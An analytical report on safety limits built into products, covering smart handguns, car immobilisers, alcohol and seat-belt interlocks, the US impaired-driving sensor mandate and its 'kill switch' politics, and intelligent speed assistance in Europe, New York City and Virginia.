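Biofire has offered little public evidence about its gun. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Twenty-Fourth Annual Report on the Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2025) says that the board asked for independent tests of the gun's security and reliability. The company could not provide them or would not say publicly whether it had commissioned any. Some board members worried that a skilled user could alter the electronics and share the method. Kloepfer may be right that the design is harder to tamper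 with, but only independent testing could establish that.

Its reliability is also uncertain. A prototype twice failed to fire in a 2023 demonstration for Reuters, according to Dawn's *Smart gun operating on facial recognition goes on sale in US*. Kloepfer blamed early mechanical parts and said the company had fully tested the software and electronics. That is plausible for a prototype, and the gun did fire at other times in the demonstration. Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric smart gun reaches pre-orders* reports that he also promised to give customers the failure rates before asking them for non-refundable payments. Bearing Arms complained that Biofire had been unwilling to send guns to reviewers.

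These guns can also fail because their batteries run out. An owner may leave a gun in a drawer for years, but the LNK9's maker recommends charging it every day, and even a "deep sleep" mode extends the battery life to only five days.

The Maryland board also pointed out that a gun that fires only for its owner would not fire for investigators, who test-fire guns to compare the marks on bullets and cartridges. Biofire could create an override for police laboratories, but criminals would then have a reason to look for it.

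How much a weak lock matters depends on who has the gun. A small child who picks up a pistol will not research its electronics, but a thief might, or could sell it to someone who will. The evidence against the iP1 therefore casts more doubt on whether such locks can make stolen guns useless than on whether they can prevent accidents with children.

### Who would buy one

Survey estimates of demand vary widely. For *The US Public's Preference for Safer Guns* (2016), Wolfson and colleagues surveyed 3,949 American adults online in January 2015. Fifty-nine per cent said that if they were buying a new handgun, they would be willing to buy a "childproof" one, meaning one that only authorised users could fire. Among gun owners, about four in ten said so.

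Crifasi and colleagues (2019) found much less enthusiasm in *Desirability of Personalized Guns Among Current Gun Owners*. In their 2016 survey of 1,444 gun owners, 79% thought licensed dealers should be able to sell personalised guns, but only 5% said they were very likely to buy one.

The two results are compatible because the questions involve different levels of commitment. Respondents can support letting a shop sell a gun without committing to anything themselves. It is also easy to express willingness to buy a childproof gun when the question does not specify a particular gun with a price and a failure rate. The appealing word "childproof" may also have increased support. Saying that a purchase is very likely means weighing the price, the risk that the gun will not fire and the guns the person already owns.

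The first survey included people who did not own guns, many of whom may never buy one. That matters less to Biofire than it would to a large manufacturer, because Kloepfer is partly aiming at first-time buyers. If even 5% of American gun owners bought a smart gun, that would be millions of guns.

The guns suit only narrow uses, which limits demand. Biofire's pistol is large and heavy, and the company did not sell a holster for it when Maryland reviewed the gun, so it does not suit people who want to carry a gun outside the home. The Sentry's ring suits police better, and a sheriff's office in Texas began using the gun to transport prisoners in 2026. The Maryland board thinks such narrow uses will discourage widespread adoption. It also warns that owners may buy more guns, because they will need different ones for different purposes.

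### How many deaths could they prevent?

About 47,000 people died from gunshots in the United States in 2023, according to Kloepfer, and about 60% of the deaths were suicides or accidents. Personalised guns could prevent only deaths in which someone fired a gun without the owner's authorisation.

The case for personalised handguns is strongest when a young child finds a loaded gun. Smoking Gun counted at least 156 unintentional shootings by children in roughly the first seven months of 2024, with 56 deaths and 106 injuries. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General cites a study of children who died in accidental shootings, which found that most had been playing with the gun. The gun was loaded and unlocked in more than 90% of the incidents, and it usually belonged to a relative. A working personalised gun would have stopped many of these shootings without the owner having to remember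 anything.

In *Unintentional and Undetermined Firearm Related Deaths*, Vernick and colleagues (2003) examined 117 gun deaths in Maryland and Milwaukee that were accidental or of undetermined intent. They judged that a personalised gun could have prevented 37% of them. Many of the other deaths involved people who would have been authorised to use the gun, such as an owner who mishandled it.

That estimate assumes every gun had the technology and it worked. If one gun in ten had it, spread evenly across households, the share would fall to about 4%. The figure could be higher if parents of young children were the most likely to buy it, or lower if most buyers would otherwise have used a safe. Americans also own hundreds of millions of ordinary guns, which will last for decades.

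Suicides are far more common, at roughly 25,000 a year according to The Trace. But many of those who die use their own gun, and a personalised gun still fires for its owner. Eileen McCarron, president of the campaign group Colorado Ceasefire, said of Biofire's gun that the risk of suicide remains for "the person who is identifiable by the machine". The technology could help when a teenager or another unauthorised member of the household tries to fire the owner's gun. Even a delay might prevent a death, because suicidal impulses can pass quickly.

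Thousands of stolen guns turn up at crime scenes every year, according to The Trace. A lock that withstood determined tampering would make a stolen gun nearly worthless, much as an engine immobiliser does for a stolen car. But while ordinary guns are so common, thieves would probably steal or buy one of those instead. The lock also would not stop someone who legally buys a personalised gun in order to shoot people, because the buyer is an authorised user.

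People's behaviour at home could also cancel some of the benefit. The Maryland board noted that Biofire markets its pistol as one that people can leave out in a living room, and warned of a false sense of security. If the owner becomes careless with an ordinary gun in the same house, a child can pick that one up instead. A family that would otherwise have had no gun may also buy this kind because it seems safe, which would give the authorised adults a means of suicide.

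## Cars that refuse to start

An engine immobiliser, like the lock in a personalised handgun, lets the owner use the machine and stops a thief. Most drivers never notice it. An alcohol interlock stops the owner, but only one whom a court or licensing agency has singled out for drunk driving. The seat-belt interlock on American cars of 1974 stopped anyone who had not buckled up, and it caused so much anger that Congress banned the requirement after little more than a year. In 2021 Congress nevertheless ordered a new device for every driver, a sensor that would keep impaired people from driving.

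### Immobilisers and car thieves

The key of a car with an immobiliser contains a small chip. When the driver tries to start the car, the car reads a code from the chip by radio, and the engine's computer lets the engine run only if the code is right. A thief who forces the door and the ignition lock still doesn't have the code. Owners only have to use the key, so the device rarely inconveniences them unless the chip fails.

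A European rule made immobilisers compulsory in all new cars from 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, used that rule to measure immobilisers' effect on car theft in the Netherlands. Simply comparing owners who choose to buy an anti-theft device with those who don't could mislead, because the buyers may also park more carefully or live where theft is common. After the rule, whether a car had an immobiliser depended largely on when it was built. The working paper, *The engine immobilizer*, describes detailed data on car models from 1995 to 2008, which let the economists compare cars by year of manufacture.

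Studies of immobilisers also had to allow for thieves switching to older cars. Suppose thieves take 100 new cars and 100 old ones a year. After the new cars get immobilisers, they take 40 new and 120 old. Thefts of new cars are now two-thirds lower than thefts of old ones, but total thefts have fallen by only a fifth, from 200 to 160. A study that treated the old cars as an unaffected comparison group would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

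Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that the device reduced car theft by 40% after allowing for displacement, down from the 50% they reported in their working paper. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars at 50 euros each, a total of 1,700 euros. In the working paper, they estimated this cost at about 1,500 euros and called it a fraction of what society gains from a prevented theft.

Displacement therefore did not cancel the benefit, though it may have done so when OxyContin users turned to heroin. For a thief who wanted a new car to sell, an older one was a poor substitute, and the number of older cars shrank every year as owners scrapped them. Some thieves have since learned to defeat particular electronic systems, so the estimate for 1995 to 2008 may not apply to immobilisers today.

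The United States did not require immobilisers. Most manufacturers fitted them anyway, but Hyundai and Kia left them out of many cheaper models. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses American insurance claims, found that immobilisers were standard on 96% of other manufacturers' 2015 models but only 26% of Hyundai's and Kia's.

Starting in 2021, videos on social media showed people how to steal these cars. According to the institute, the rate of theft claims for the two brands in the first half of 2023 was more than ten times the rate three years earlier. By February 2023, federal officials had linked the trend to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. Many of the thieves were teenagers out for a ride, and even a modest obstacle might have stopped them.

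Hyundai and Kia offered a free software update for about 8 million cars. The institute later found that Hyundais with the update had about half as many theft claims as similar cars without it. Their vandalism claims were higher, however, probably because thieves could not see from outside that a car had the update and broke in before discovering that it would not start.

Manufacturers had voluntarily fitted immobilisers to most cars, but not to some of the cheapest, whose buyers probably never thought to ask about them. A legal requirement would have put immobilisers in those cars too, for a small part of the price of a car.

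### Alcohol interlocks for convicted drivers

An alcohol interlock requires much more of the driver, who must blow into a handset before starting the car. A fuel cell in the handset produces an electric current from any alcohol in the breath, and the device blocks the starter if the reading is too high. The threshold is usually far below the legal limit for driving. A typical American setting is about 0.02 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, while the legal limit in most states is 0.08.

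The driver may not stay sober after a clean first sample, or someone else may have given it, so the device requires more samples at irregular intervals during the journey. If the driver fails or skips one of these retests, the engine keeps running, because stopping suddenly in traffic could cause a crash. Many models sound the horn or flash the lights until the driver pulls over and turns off the engine.

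The interlock also records the time and result of each test, any missed tests, and signs of tampering. A service centre downloads the data, often every month or two, and sends it to the court or agency in charge of the case, so a driver who bypasses the interlock may still have to explain the record.

*In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), reports a total that averages nearly 300,000 blocked attempts a year. This count doesn't measure how many drunk journeys the devices prevented, because one person may try several times in an evening, and some would have given up or called a taxi anyway.

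Studies of reoffending are better evidence. Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy reviewed the research for the Cochrane Collaboration in 2004 and found only one trial that had assigned offenders at random. Random assignment matters because offenders who volunteer for an interlock may already be more determined to change. In that trial, drivers in the interlock programme were about a third as likely to reoffend as the comparison group while they had the device. Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in 2011 and found that the typical reduction in rearrests was 67%.

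Both reviews found that the benefit disappeared once the device was removed. The interlock had stopped people from driving drunk, but it hadn't changed how they drank or whether they would drive drunk without it. Some states therefore keep it installed until the driver has gone several months without a failed test. The stored data can help states decide when to remove it, because drivers who fail many tests are more likely to reoffend later.

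Evidence on evasion is weaker because a successful evasion may leave no trace. Interlock programmes find tampering, false samples and offenders who drive another car, and many now require a camera that photographs whoever is blowing. The 67% reduction in rearrests already reflects some of this evasion, because rearrests are counted from the driver's record, whatever car the person was driving. The figure excludes offenders the police never caught.

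A bigger problem is that many offenders never get an interlock. They may say they have no car, or wait out a licence suspension and perhaps drive illegally in the meantime. Elder and colleagues concluded that the device's benefit to the public was limited because only a small proportion of offenders installed it. Even so, Kaufman and Wiebe estimated in 2016 that requiring interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving cut deaths in alcohol-related crashes by 15% in the American states that did so.

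The public has accepted alcohol interlocks fairly easily, although they are more intrusive than the seat-belt interlock was. Sober drivers with clean records never have to use one. Offenders who resent the device have little political support, and their alternative may be losing the right to drive.

### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American car safety standards, wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with air bags. When air bags fell behind schedule, it required seat-belt ignition interlocks as a stopgap on all cars of the 1974 model year, starting on 15 August 1973, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). A car with an interlock would not start unless the people in front had fastened their belts.

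The Truth About Cars' *1974* (2011) cites a study in which 7% of drivers of 1973 cars with a warning buzzer wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 48% of drivers of 1974 models.

Many of the others had disabled the interlock. The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly cited a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found that 41% of drivers of 1974 models had bypassed the device. She said she had bypassed hers too, and complained that the law had prevented her dealer from doing it for her.

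Few built-in limits can have been circumvented so widely and so quickly, yet this one still seems to have made seat belt use almost seven times as common. The people who disabled it mostly put themselves at risk, so each driver it did persuade was a clear gain. A gun lock that two-fifths of thieves could defeat would be much less successful, because those thieves could endanger other people.

The political result was very different. Congress received more letters complaining about the seat-belt interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor dismissed. Drivers had to deal with the device on every trip, even to move the car from the garage to the street. A bag of shopping on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. Many people also felt that wearing a belt was their own business, an argument that was harder to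 make about drunk driving.

The House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly for a ban proposed by Louis Wyman of New Hampshire, as Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974) reported. President Ford signed the ban into law in October 1974, about 14 months after the rule took effect.

Congress ended the requirement, limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds, and let owners disable interlocks they already had. According to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought*, the same act gave Congress 60 days to veto any future rule on air bags. By imposing a hard block that people hated, NHTSA lost some of its power to require milder devices too.

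The effect on drivers faded gradually. A survey in Automotive Fleet a few years later found belt use of 29.2% in 1974 models, 24.2% in 1975 models and 21.1% in 1976 models. Belt use was normally higher in newer cars, and NHTSA attributed the reversal to interlocks that still worked.

The ban lasted much longer than the device, and NHTSA still could not require an interlock when the National Academies studied belt technology in the early 2000s. By then, three-quarters of Americans were wearing belts, compared with 90% to 95% of people in Canada, Australia and several northern European countries. In 2012 Congress relaxed the ban slightly by letting manufacturers use interlocks to meet a safety standard, but the agency still could not order them to.

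Researchers have since tried gentler versions. In a 2019 experiment for IIHS, Kidd and Singer lent cars to 49 drivers who did not always buckle up and had recently been ticketed for it. Some cars had an interlock that limited speed until the driver fastened the belt, and others had a reminder that sounded for much longer than usual. Each raised belt use by about a third compared with a brief, intermittent reminder. The groups were small and the drivers had the cars for only a week at a time, but the result gives little reason to risk another fight over interlocks when a persistent reminder may work as well.

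As a compromise, some General Motors models have a "Buckle to Drive" feature that keeps an unbelted driver from shifting out of park, but only for up to 20 seconds. Parents can turn it on for teenage drivers. The delay reminds people who forgot their belt and still lets a driver leave in an emergency, but it does little about someone who is prepared to wait.

### A sensor for impaired drivers in every new car

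The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of November 2021 revived the idea of a limit on all drivers. Section 24220 orders NHTSA to require new passenger cars to have technology that detects impairment and will then "prevent or limit" driving. The technology must work passively, without the driver doing anything, so an ordinary interlock with a mouthpiece would not qualify.

Congress was willing to try again because drunk driving kills so many people. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, counts 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was over the 0.08 limit, about 30% of all road deaths. EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026) cites an NHTSA count of 11,904 for 2024.

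One way to meet the law is to measure the driver's alcohol level. Since 2008 NHTSA and a group representing carmakers have funded a research programme to develop two sensors, one that tests the driver's breath and one that tests the skin when the driver touches the sensor. These could check whether the driver is over the legal limit before the car moves, but would not detect drugs or exhaustion.

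The other way is to watch the driver, using a camera to follow the eyes and face and the car's sensors to record swerving. This might catch dangerous driving whatever its cause, but some of the evidence appears only once the car is on the road. NHTSA's first public consultation on the rule, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), acknowledged that engineers have no agreed definition of "impairment". It covered drowsiness and distraction as well as alcohol, but left out drugs because the technology for detecting them was too immature.

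Those conditions need different responses. An alarm may be enough to make a distracted driver look up, but it cannot make a drunk driver sober. If the system mistakes tiredness for drunkenness, it may disable the car of someone who needed only a warning and a rest.

NHTSA thinks that keeping a parked car from moving would probably work, but warns that stopping one in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences. Alcohol interlocks avoid this problem by leaving the engine on during retests. The words "or limit" in the law also allow a milder response, such as holding the car to a low speed, as speed limiters do. NHTSA is also studying a dashboard warning light, but a light alone would neither prevent nor limit driving.

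The law set a deadline of 15 November 2024 for a final rule. NHTSA published its consultation that January and received more than 3,000 comments, but it has not proposed a rule. The law allows an extension of up to three years, to November 2027. The 2026 report gives no date. Once a rule is issued, manufacturers have two to three years to comply, so a rule issued at the end of the extension would not bind them until late 2029 at the earliest.

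NHTSA's main reason for the delay is that the technology is not ready. It knows of no production car that can passively measure whether a driver has reached a blood alcohol level of 0.08. State agencies have tested a sensor from the research programme in their own vehicles, but the driver must breathe towards it.

Testing is another obstacle. A safety standard has to be objective enough that a manufacturer can tell whether a car will pass before selling it. A drunk volunteer breathes slightly differently each time, so NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. But it still has no production cars with alcohol sensors on which to develop the full test, and manufacturers have little reason to fit an expensive sensor before they know what the test will be.

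Safety ratings may help to break that circle. IIHS plans to include features that address risks such as impaired driving in the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, and NHTSA is considering adding information about such features to its own ratings. Some manufacturers might then fit the technology by choice, although buyers who drink and drive would presumably be the least interested in it. Those cars would show how the technology performs before the government requires it of everyone.

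### What a small error rate means

American drivers make about 227 billion trips a year, according to an estimate that NHTSA cites, or roughly 622 million a day. The agency also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, which is about 350,000 a day. Suppose every car had a sensor that judged 99.9% of sober drivers and 99.9% of drunk drivers correctly. On an average day it would

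- stop nearly all of the 350,000 drunk trips, missing about 350
- wrongly stop about 620,000 sober trips.

Only about 36% of the refusals would be correct, for the same reason that a gun-part detector in a 3D printer would mostly refuse harmless jobs. For at least half to be correct, the sensor could wrongly refuse at most about one sober trip in 1,800.

NHTSA estimates that a system with 99.9% accuracy would make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, although 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million. It does not explain why its figure is lower. It may be assuming that most errors would involve people who had drunk something and were close to the limit, in which case a sober person would face much less risk of an error than the simple calculation implies. NHTSA knows of no technology that claims to come anywhere near 99.9%.

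At that rate, a driver who makes 1,000 trips a year would expect one wrongful refusal a year if errors were spread evenly among drivers. But they may not be, because a camera that misread a drooping eyelid as a sign of drunkenness would refuse the same person repeatedly. Letting the driver retake the test would help with random errors but not with a consistent error like this.

Whether one refusal a year is tolerable depends on how long it lasts. A two-minute wait would be a nuisance, but a car that stayed off until morning could leave someone stranded in the cold or unable to escape a violent partner. A fair comparison must also count the hundreds of thousands of drunk trips the system would prevent each day, which opponents usually leave out when they talk about stranded sober drivers.

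### The "kill switch" dispute

Opponents in Congress call the technology a "kill switch". Representative Andrew Clyde said the government "should never have the authority to take control of Americans' cars" (Office of Rep. Michael Cloud, *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*). MADD (2026) replies that the law does not authorise remote shutdown, tracking or official access to driving data.

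MADD is right about what the law requires. The car's own system would decide whether to let the driver drive, and the government would have no switch to disable the car. But the law's failure to authorise data collection does not necessarily stop manufacturers from doing it, and a system that monitors drivers' eyes will produce valuable data. NHTSA has asked the public how best to protect privacy. A rule that kept the readings inside the car, as Biofire says its smart gun does with fingerprints, would address much of this concern.

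Tennant (2026), writing in The New American, says that the law requires the technology to be "open", so that outsiders could reach the data, but the law's definition of the technology contains no such condition. Tennant also quotes a better objection from Representative Thomas Massie, who asked how you would "appeal your roadside conviction" when the car shut down. The driver would bear the consequences of a refusal at once and might have no way to challenge it, even though it is not a conviction. The records that Rich favours keeping would help only afterwards.

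Supporters rely on an IIHS estimate, cited by MADD, that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully in place. That is over four-fifths of recent annual drunk-driving deaths. Saving that many lives would require nearly every car to have a working sensor and few drunk drivers to get past it. The benefit would also arrive slowly, because cars last for many years. Owners may disable the sensors, as they did the 1974 interlock, although the public would sympathize with them less than it did with Schlafly.

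Massie has twice failed to stop the House from funding the rule. The Federalist (2023) reports that his first amendment lost by 229 votes to 201 in November 2023. His second lost by 268 to 164 on 22 January 2026, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House* notes that 57 Republicans voted against it. The House turned against the belt interlock in 1974 after millions of people had experienced it, but no driver has yet had to use the new sensors, so these votes are weak evidence of how the public would react to them.

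Opponents did better in committee, where the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 in June 2026 to approve a transport spending bill with an amendment blocking money for the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). MADD complained that the amendment allowed the transport secretary to study the technology instead of requiring regulation. In July Representative Scott Perry was promoting a separate bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, to repeal the requirement, according to McGreevy's *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'* (2026).

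Social media posts that summer said kill switches would arrive in 2027. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rejected the rumour. On 24 October, *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the technology, confirmed that NHTSA had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule.

In early December 2026 the requirement remains law, but no carmaker has to act on it. Congress has not finished the spending bill that the committee approved. A temporary law keeps most transport programmes running at the previous year's funding levels until 11 December, according to Mass Transit's *Surface Transportation programs extended to December 2026* (2026). Opponents can try again to cut off the money when Congress decides what will replace the temporary law.

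## Trucks, cars and scooters that hold to a speed limit

A car can measure its own speed far more easily than it can detect whether its driver is drunk, but it may not have data on the local speed limit. A fixed limiter doesn't need that data because it caps the vehicle at one top speed everywhere. Truck fleets have used fixed limiters for decades, but a truck capped at 65 mph can still do 65 on a street where the limit is 25.

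Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) detects the speed limit on the road and adapts when the limit changes. Some versions only warn the driver, while others hold the vehicle to the limit. The European Union has required some form of ISA in all new cars since July 2024, but drivers can switch it off. New York City has put a version without an off switch in its own vehicles, and some American states order one for repeat speeders.

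### How a car works out the limit

A camera reads speed limit signs, and a satellite receiver gives a position that the software matches to a road on a digital map. Some systems use only one of these sources. In systems that use both, the two can disagree, for example at roadworks with a temporary limit. The EU's technical rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), give priority to a sign that shows a number. The system must register the new limit within two seconds after the car passes the sign.

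The software then compares the limit with the car's speed. If the car is going too fast, the system may sound a warning, push back against the accelerator pedal, or stop the engine from adding speed. New York's device does not brake, as Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024) explain in *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings*. So a car that enters a slower street coasts down to the new limit, and a car rolling downhill can exceed the limit.

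Sign readings and map data can both be wrong. The British consumer group Which? says systems can pick up unofficial signs and signs for parallel roads. Maps can give the wrong limit where one road runs beside or above another, because a small error in position can match the car to the wrong road. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) gives the example of a car on a 65 mph highway whose device registers the 35 mph limit of a street next to it.

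If a car reads the speed limit as too low, a system that only warns gives a false alarm. A system with a hard block wrongly refuses to let the car go faster, which could leave the driver unable to keep up with fast traffic. If the car reads the limit as too high, the driver can speed without any sign that something is wrong.

New York's fleet managers corrected the worst places by hand, drawing geofences around them with the right limit. They later noticed that the city's vehicle-tracking system had already had trouble in the same places, so other fleets could find many of these errors before installing the devices. If a device loses its position and cannot determine the limit, it applies either no limit or a preset top speed. EU rules let a car display a guess, but only with a question mark beside the number.

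### Fixed limiters on trucks

European law has required fixed limiters on the heaviest trucks since the 1990s. It now requires them on most goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes, set to 90 km/h (56 mph), and on buses, set to 100 km/h.

A truck often belongs to the driver's employer, which saves fuel when the truck goes more slowly and so has a reason to keep the limiter working. An owner-driver who is paid by the load may gain from defeating it. Roadside inspectors do find altered limiters, but their figures are a poor guide to how common alteration is, because they tend to stop trucks they already suspect and may miss a well-hidden alteration. Still, police can easily notice a truck doing 110 km/h on a motorway, so this kind of circumvention is harder to hide than most.

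In the United States, the American Trucking Associations and a group of large carriers petitioned for a rule requiring speed limiters. In 2016, NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, proposed requiring them on vehicles over 26,000 pounds (11.8 tonnes). The agencies considered caps of 60, 65 and 68 mph, and estimated that a 65 mph cap would save between 63 and 214 lives a year.

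Smaller operators fought the proposal. FMCSA received 15,638 comments after it announced in 2022 that it would go ahead. More than 15,000 included objections, and about 300 offered some support. Many drivers feared that cars would run into slower trucks or take risks to pass them. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association said that drivers would cover fewer miles and earn less. Some commenters on the 2016 proposal predicted that truckers would speed on local streets to make up time lost on the highway.

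FMCSA and NHTSA withdrew the proposal in July 2025. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025) explains that the safety case was not clear enough and that the rule raised concerns about federal power over the states. The agencies' estimate of lives saved counted only the benefit of less severe crashes, and they had never been able to estimate how many crashes the limiters would prevent or cause. Automatic emergency braking, which more trucks now have, might also prevent some of the same deaths.

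These were real gaps in the evidence. FMCSA and NHTSA also argued that a rule was less necessary because new heavy trucks already have the equipment and operators can choose to use it. This argument is weaker because the companies that choose a low cap are probably not the ones whose trucks go fastest.

### What Europe requires in new cars

The EU applied its ISA requirement to new models in July 2022 and to every new car two years later. Cars already on the road are exempt, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. Manufacturers can choose between four forms of feedback:

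- a flashing symbol followed by a sound
- a flashing symbol followed by a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal
- a stiffer pedal alone
- speed control, which tries to hold the car at or below the limit.

The European Commission kept the warnings short "to minimise driver annoyance". The sound begins after six seconds if the car is slightly over the limit, or after three if it is 30% over, and must last no more than five seconds. After that, the driver can generally keep speeding without hearing it again until the car drops below the limit and exceeds it once more, or the limit falls. If the warning is a stiffer accelerator pedal, it can last up to 20 seconds.

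The driver can override any of the four. With speed control, the driver can go faster by pressing the pedal harder. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the law behind the technical rules, also requires an off switch. The system comes back on each time the driver starts the car, and switching it on again must take no more steps than switching it off.

Legislators settled for this partly because the technology makes mistakes. The European Union gave the example of false warnings caused by bad weather or conflicting road markings. Signs may also be missing, damaged or badly placed, so the Commission made the driver responsible for obeying the law and described ISA as "a best-effort driver assistance system". The Commission did not want to require a car to understand signs better than an average person.

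To pass the accuracy test, a system has to identify the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance driven, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. The test leaves out damaged signs, fog and heavy rain. A car that only just passed could show the wrong limit, or none, for one kilometre in ten. This may be good enough for a five-second warning, but few people would accept a car that held them to the wrong speed that often.

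The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, thought the Commission had conceded too much. It accepted that drivers could override the system but objected to the sound warning. Its *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* argued that nobody had tested this type of warning in a trial, and that drivers in a 2020 study had found sounds the most annoying form of feedback. It also cited a survey by the carmakers' association, which found that drivers would be 90% likely to switch off a sound warning. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* favoured systems, available in some cars since 2015, that cut engine power at the speed limit.

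### Do drivers leave it on?

Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars* reports that 46% of drivers in a British survey switched their speed assistance off at least some of the time, the highest share for any driver-assistance feature it asked about. This figure is not comparable with the carmakers' 90%, because the survey covered several kinds of speed assistance and "some of the time" could mean once a month.

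Most people who turned speed assistance off said they did not need it, whereas half of those who switched off lane-keeping assistance called it dangerous, annoying or distracting. More accurate maps might therefore win over fewer drivers than engineers hope, because people who think they are good judges of speed may switch off even a system that never makes a mistake.

Truck drivers in Germany seem more tolerant of ISA. In a survey by the German Road Safety Council, 16% did not use it regularly, compared with 56% for lane-keeping assistance, according to Trans.info. But ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* reports that 53% found frequent warnings, errors and interventions from their assistance systems distracting or annoying, and that about 32% had received no instruction in using the technology. Training and fewer false alarms could help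 these drivers more than a stricter rule would.

Neither survey measured how fast people drove. The EU rules should produce better evidence on use, because manufacturers have to report the share of driving time or distance with ISA on, and how often drivers exceed the limit it displays. They have to do this every six months for two years from July 2024. The Commission gave itself until the end of 2025 to assess the different kinds of feedback. Showing that ISA prevents crashes would still require accident records from similar cars with and without it.

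Because ISA switches back on automatically at every start, it probably improves safety more than the surveys suggest. Drivers who resent it will turn it off each morning, but those who carelessly miss a sign will usually still get the warning.

### New York City's own vehicles

In 2022, New York City fitted 50 vehicles with a stricter form of ISA that city employees cannot switch off. It later fitted the system to about 500, including school buses and heavy trucks. The device stops a vehicle from accelerating once it is 11 mph over the posted limit, and caps it at 65 mph everywhere. Drivers can press a button to suspend the limit for 15 seconds in an emergency or an unusual situation.

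Yahoodik and colleagues compared 270 of these vehicles with similar ones that had no limiter. They counted only time spent driving faster than, or exactly at, 5 mph below the limit, because a driver stuck in traffic has no chance to speed. In the equipped vehicles, the share of that time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell from 3.17% to 1.14%, a drop of 64%. In the comparison group, it rose from 3.13% to 3.43%. If severe speeding in the equipped vehicles would otherwise have risen at the same rate, the limiter reduced it by about 67%.

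The comparison group makes this much stronger evidence than a survey. The vehicles stayed within the enforced limit for 99.74% of their driving time in the city, but this is less impressive because most of that time is spent in slow traffic. The figure would have been about 99.3% before the limiter.

Drivers spent as much time as before going up to 11 mph over the limit, a range in which the device does nothing. The effect also varied by type of road.

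| Posted limit (mph) | Speed at which the device acts (mph) | Margin over the limit | Fall in severe speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36 | 44% | 50% |
| 30 | 41 | 37% | 55% |
| 35 | 46 | 31% | 64% |
| 40 | 51 | 28% | 54% |
| 45 | 56 | 24% | 77% |
| 50 | 61 | 22% | 82% |

The limiter was therefore most lenient on the streets where people walk and cycle. For a person hit by a vehicle, an increase in speed from 20 to 31 mph raises the risk of death much more than an increase from 50 to 61 mph. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest a margin of 10% or 20% of the posted limit instead, or at most 4 mph in a 20 mph zone.

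The city also fitted the device to vehicles with a record of speeding. Severe speeding in 130 of them fell by 49%, although milder speeding rose slightly. This result is less certain because it compares only the 30 days before the device was fitted with the 30 days after. Because the city chose vehicles with bad records, some would probably have improved anyway, as unusually bad months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

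Early coverage focused on the override, which lets drivers exceed the limit for 15 seconds. Streetsblog New York City's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023) reported that drivers had used it hundreds of times in four months. With 50 vehicles, even 900 uses would average about one per vehicle per week. An override used this rarely can answer the objection that drivers may need to speed in an emergency, without making the limit pointless.

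The public may be readier for such limits than politicians assume. In an IIHS survey of 1,802 American drivers, cited in the evaluation, 64% said they would accept a system that warned them when they were speeding, and about 52% said they would accept one that prevented them from speeding. Drivers who often sped were less willing. Support for a hypothetical device could easily fall once drivers had to live with it, as happened with the seat-belt interlock.

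New York has since decided on a much larger program, with more than 7,000 vehicles planned, according to an October 2025 headline in Government Fleet. The pilot measured speeding, not crashes, but with a fleet of that size it should eventually be possible to tell whether injuries fall too.

### Limiters for people who keep speeding

On 1 July 2026, Virginia became the first state to put court-ordered speed limiters into use, according to WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders*. About 100 drivers had received one by early November. These limiters are stricter than those in New York's fleet because they hold the car to the posted limit itself. Hurd reports that drivers can override the limiter to go 5 mph faster for 30 seconds, but only twice each time they start the car.

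Like an alcohol interlock, the device is for people who have already broken the law. The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* requires offenders to fit one to every vehicle they own and bans them from driving any car without one. They pay for it unless they are too poor. The device must record every attempt to tamper with it, and tampering is a crime that can lead to jail.

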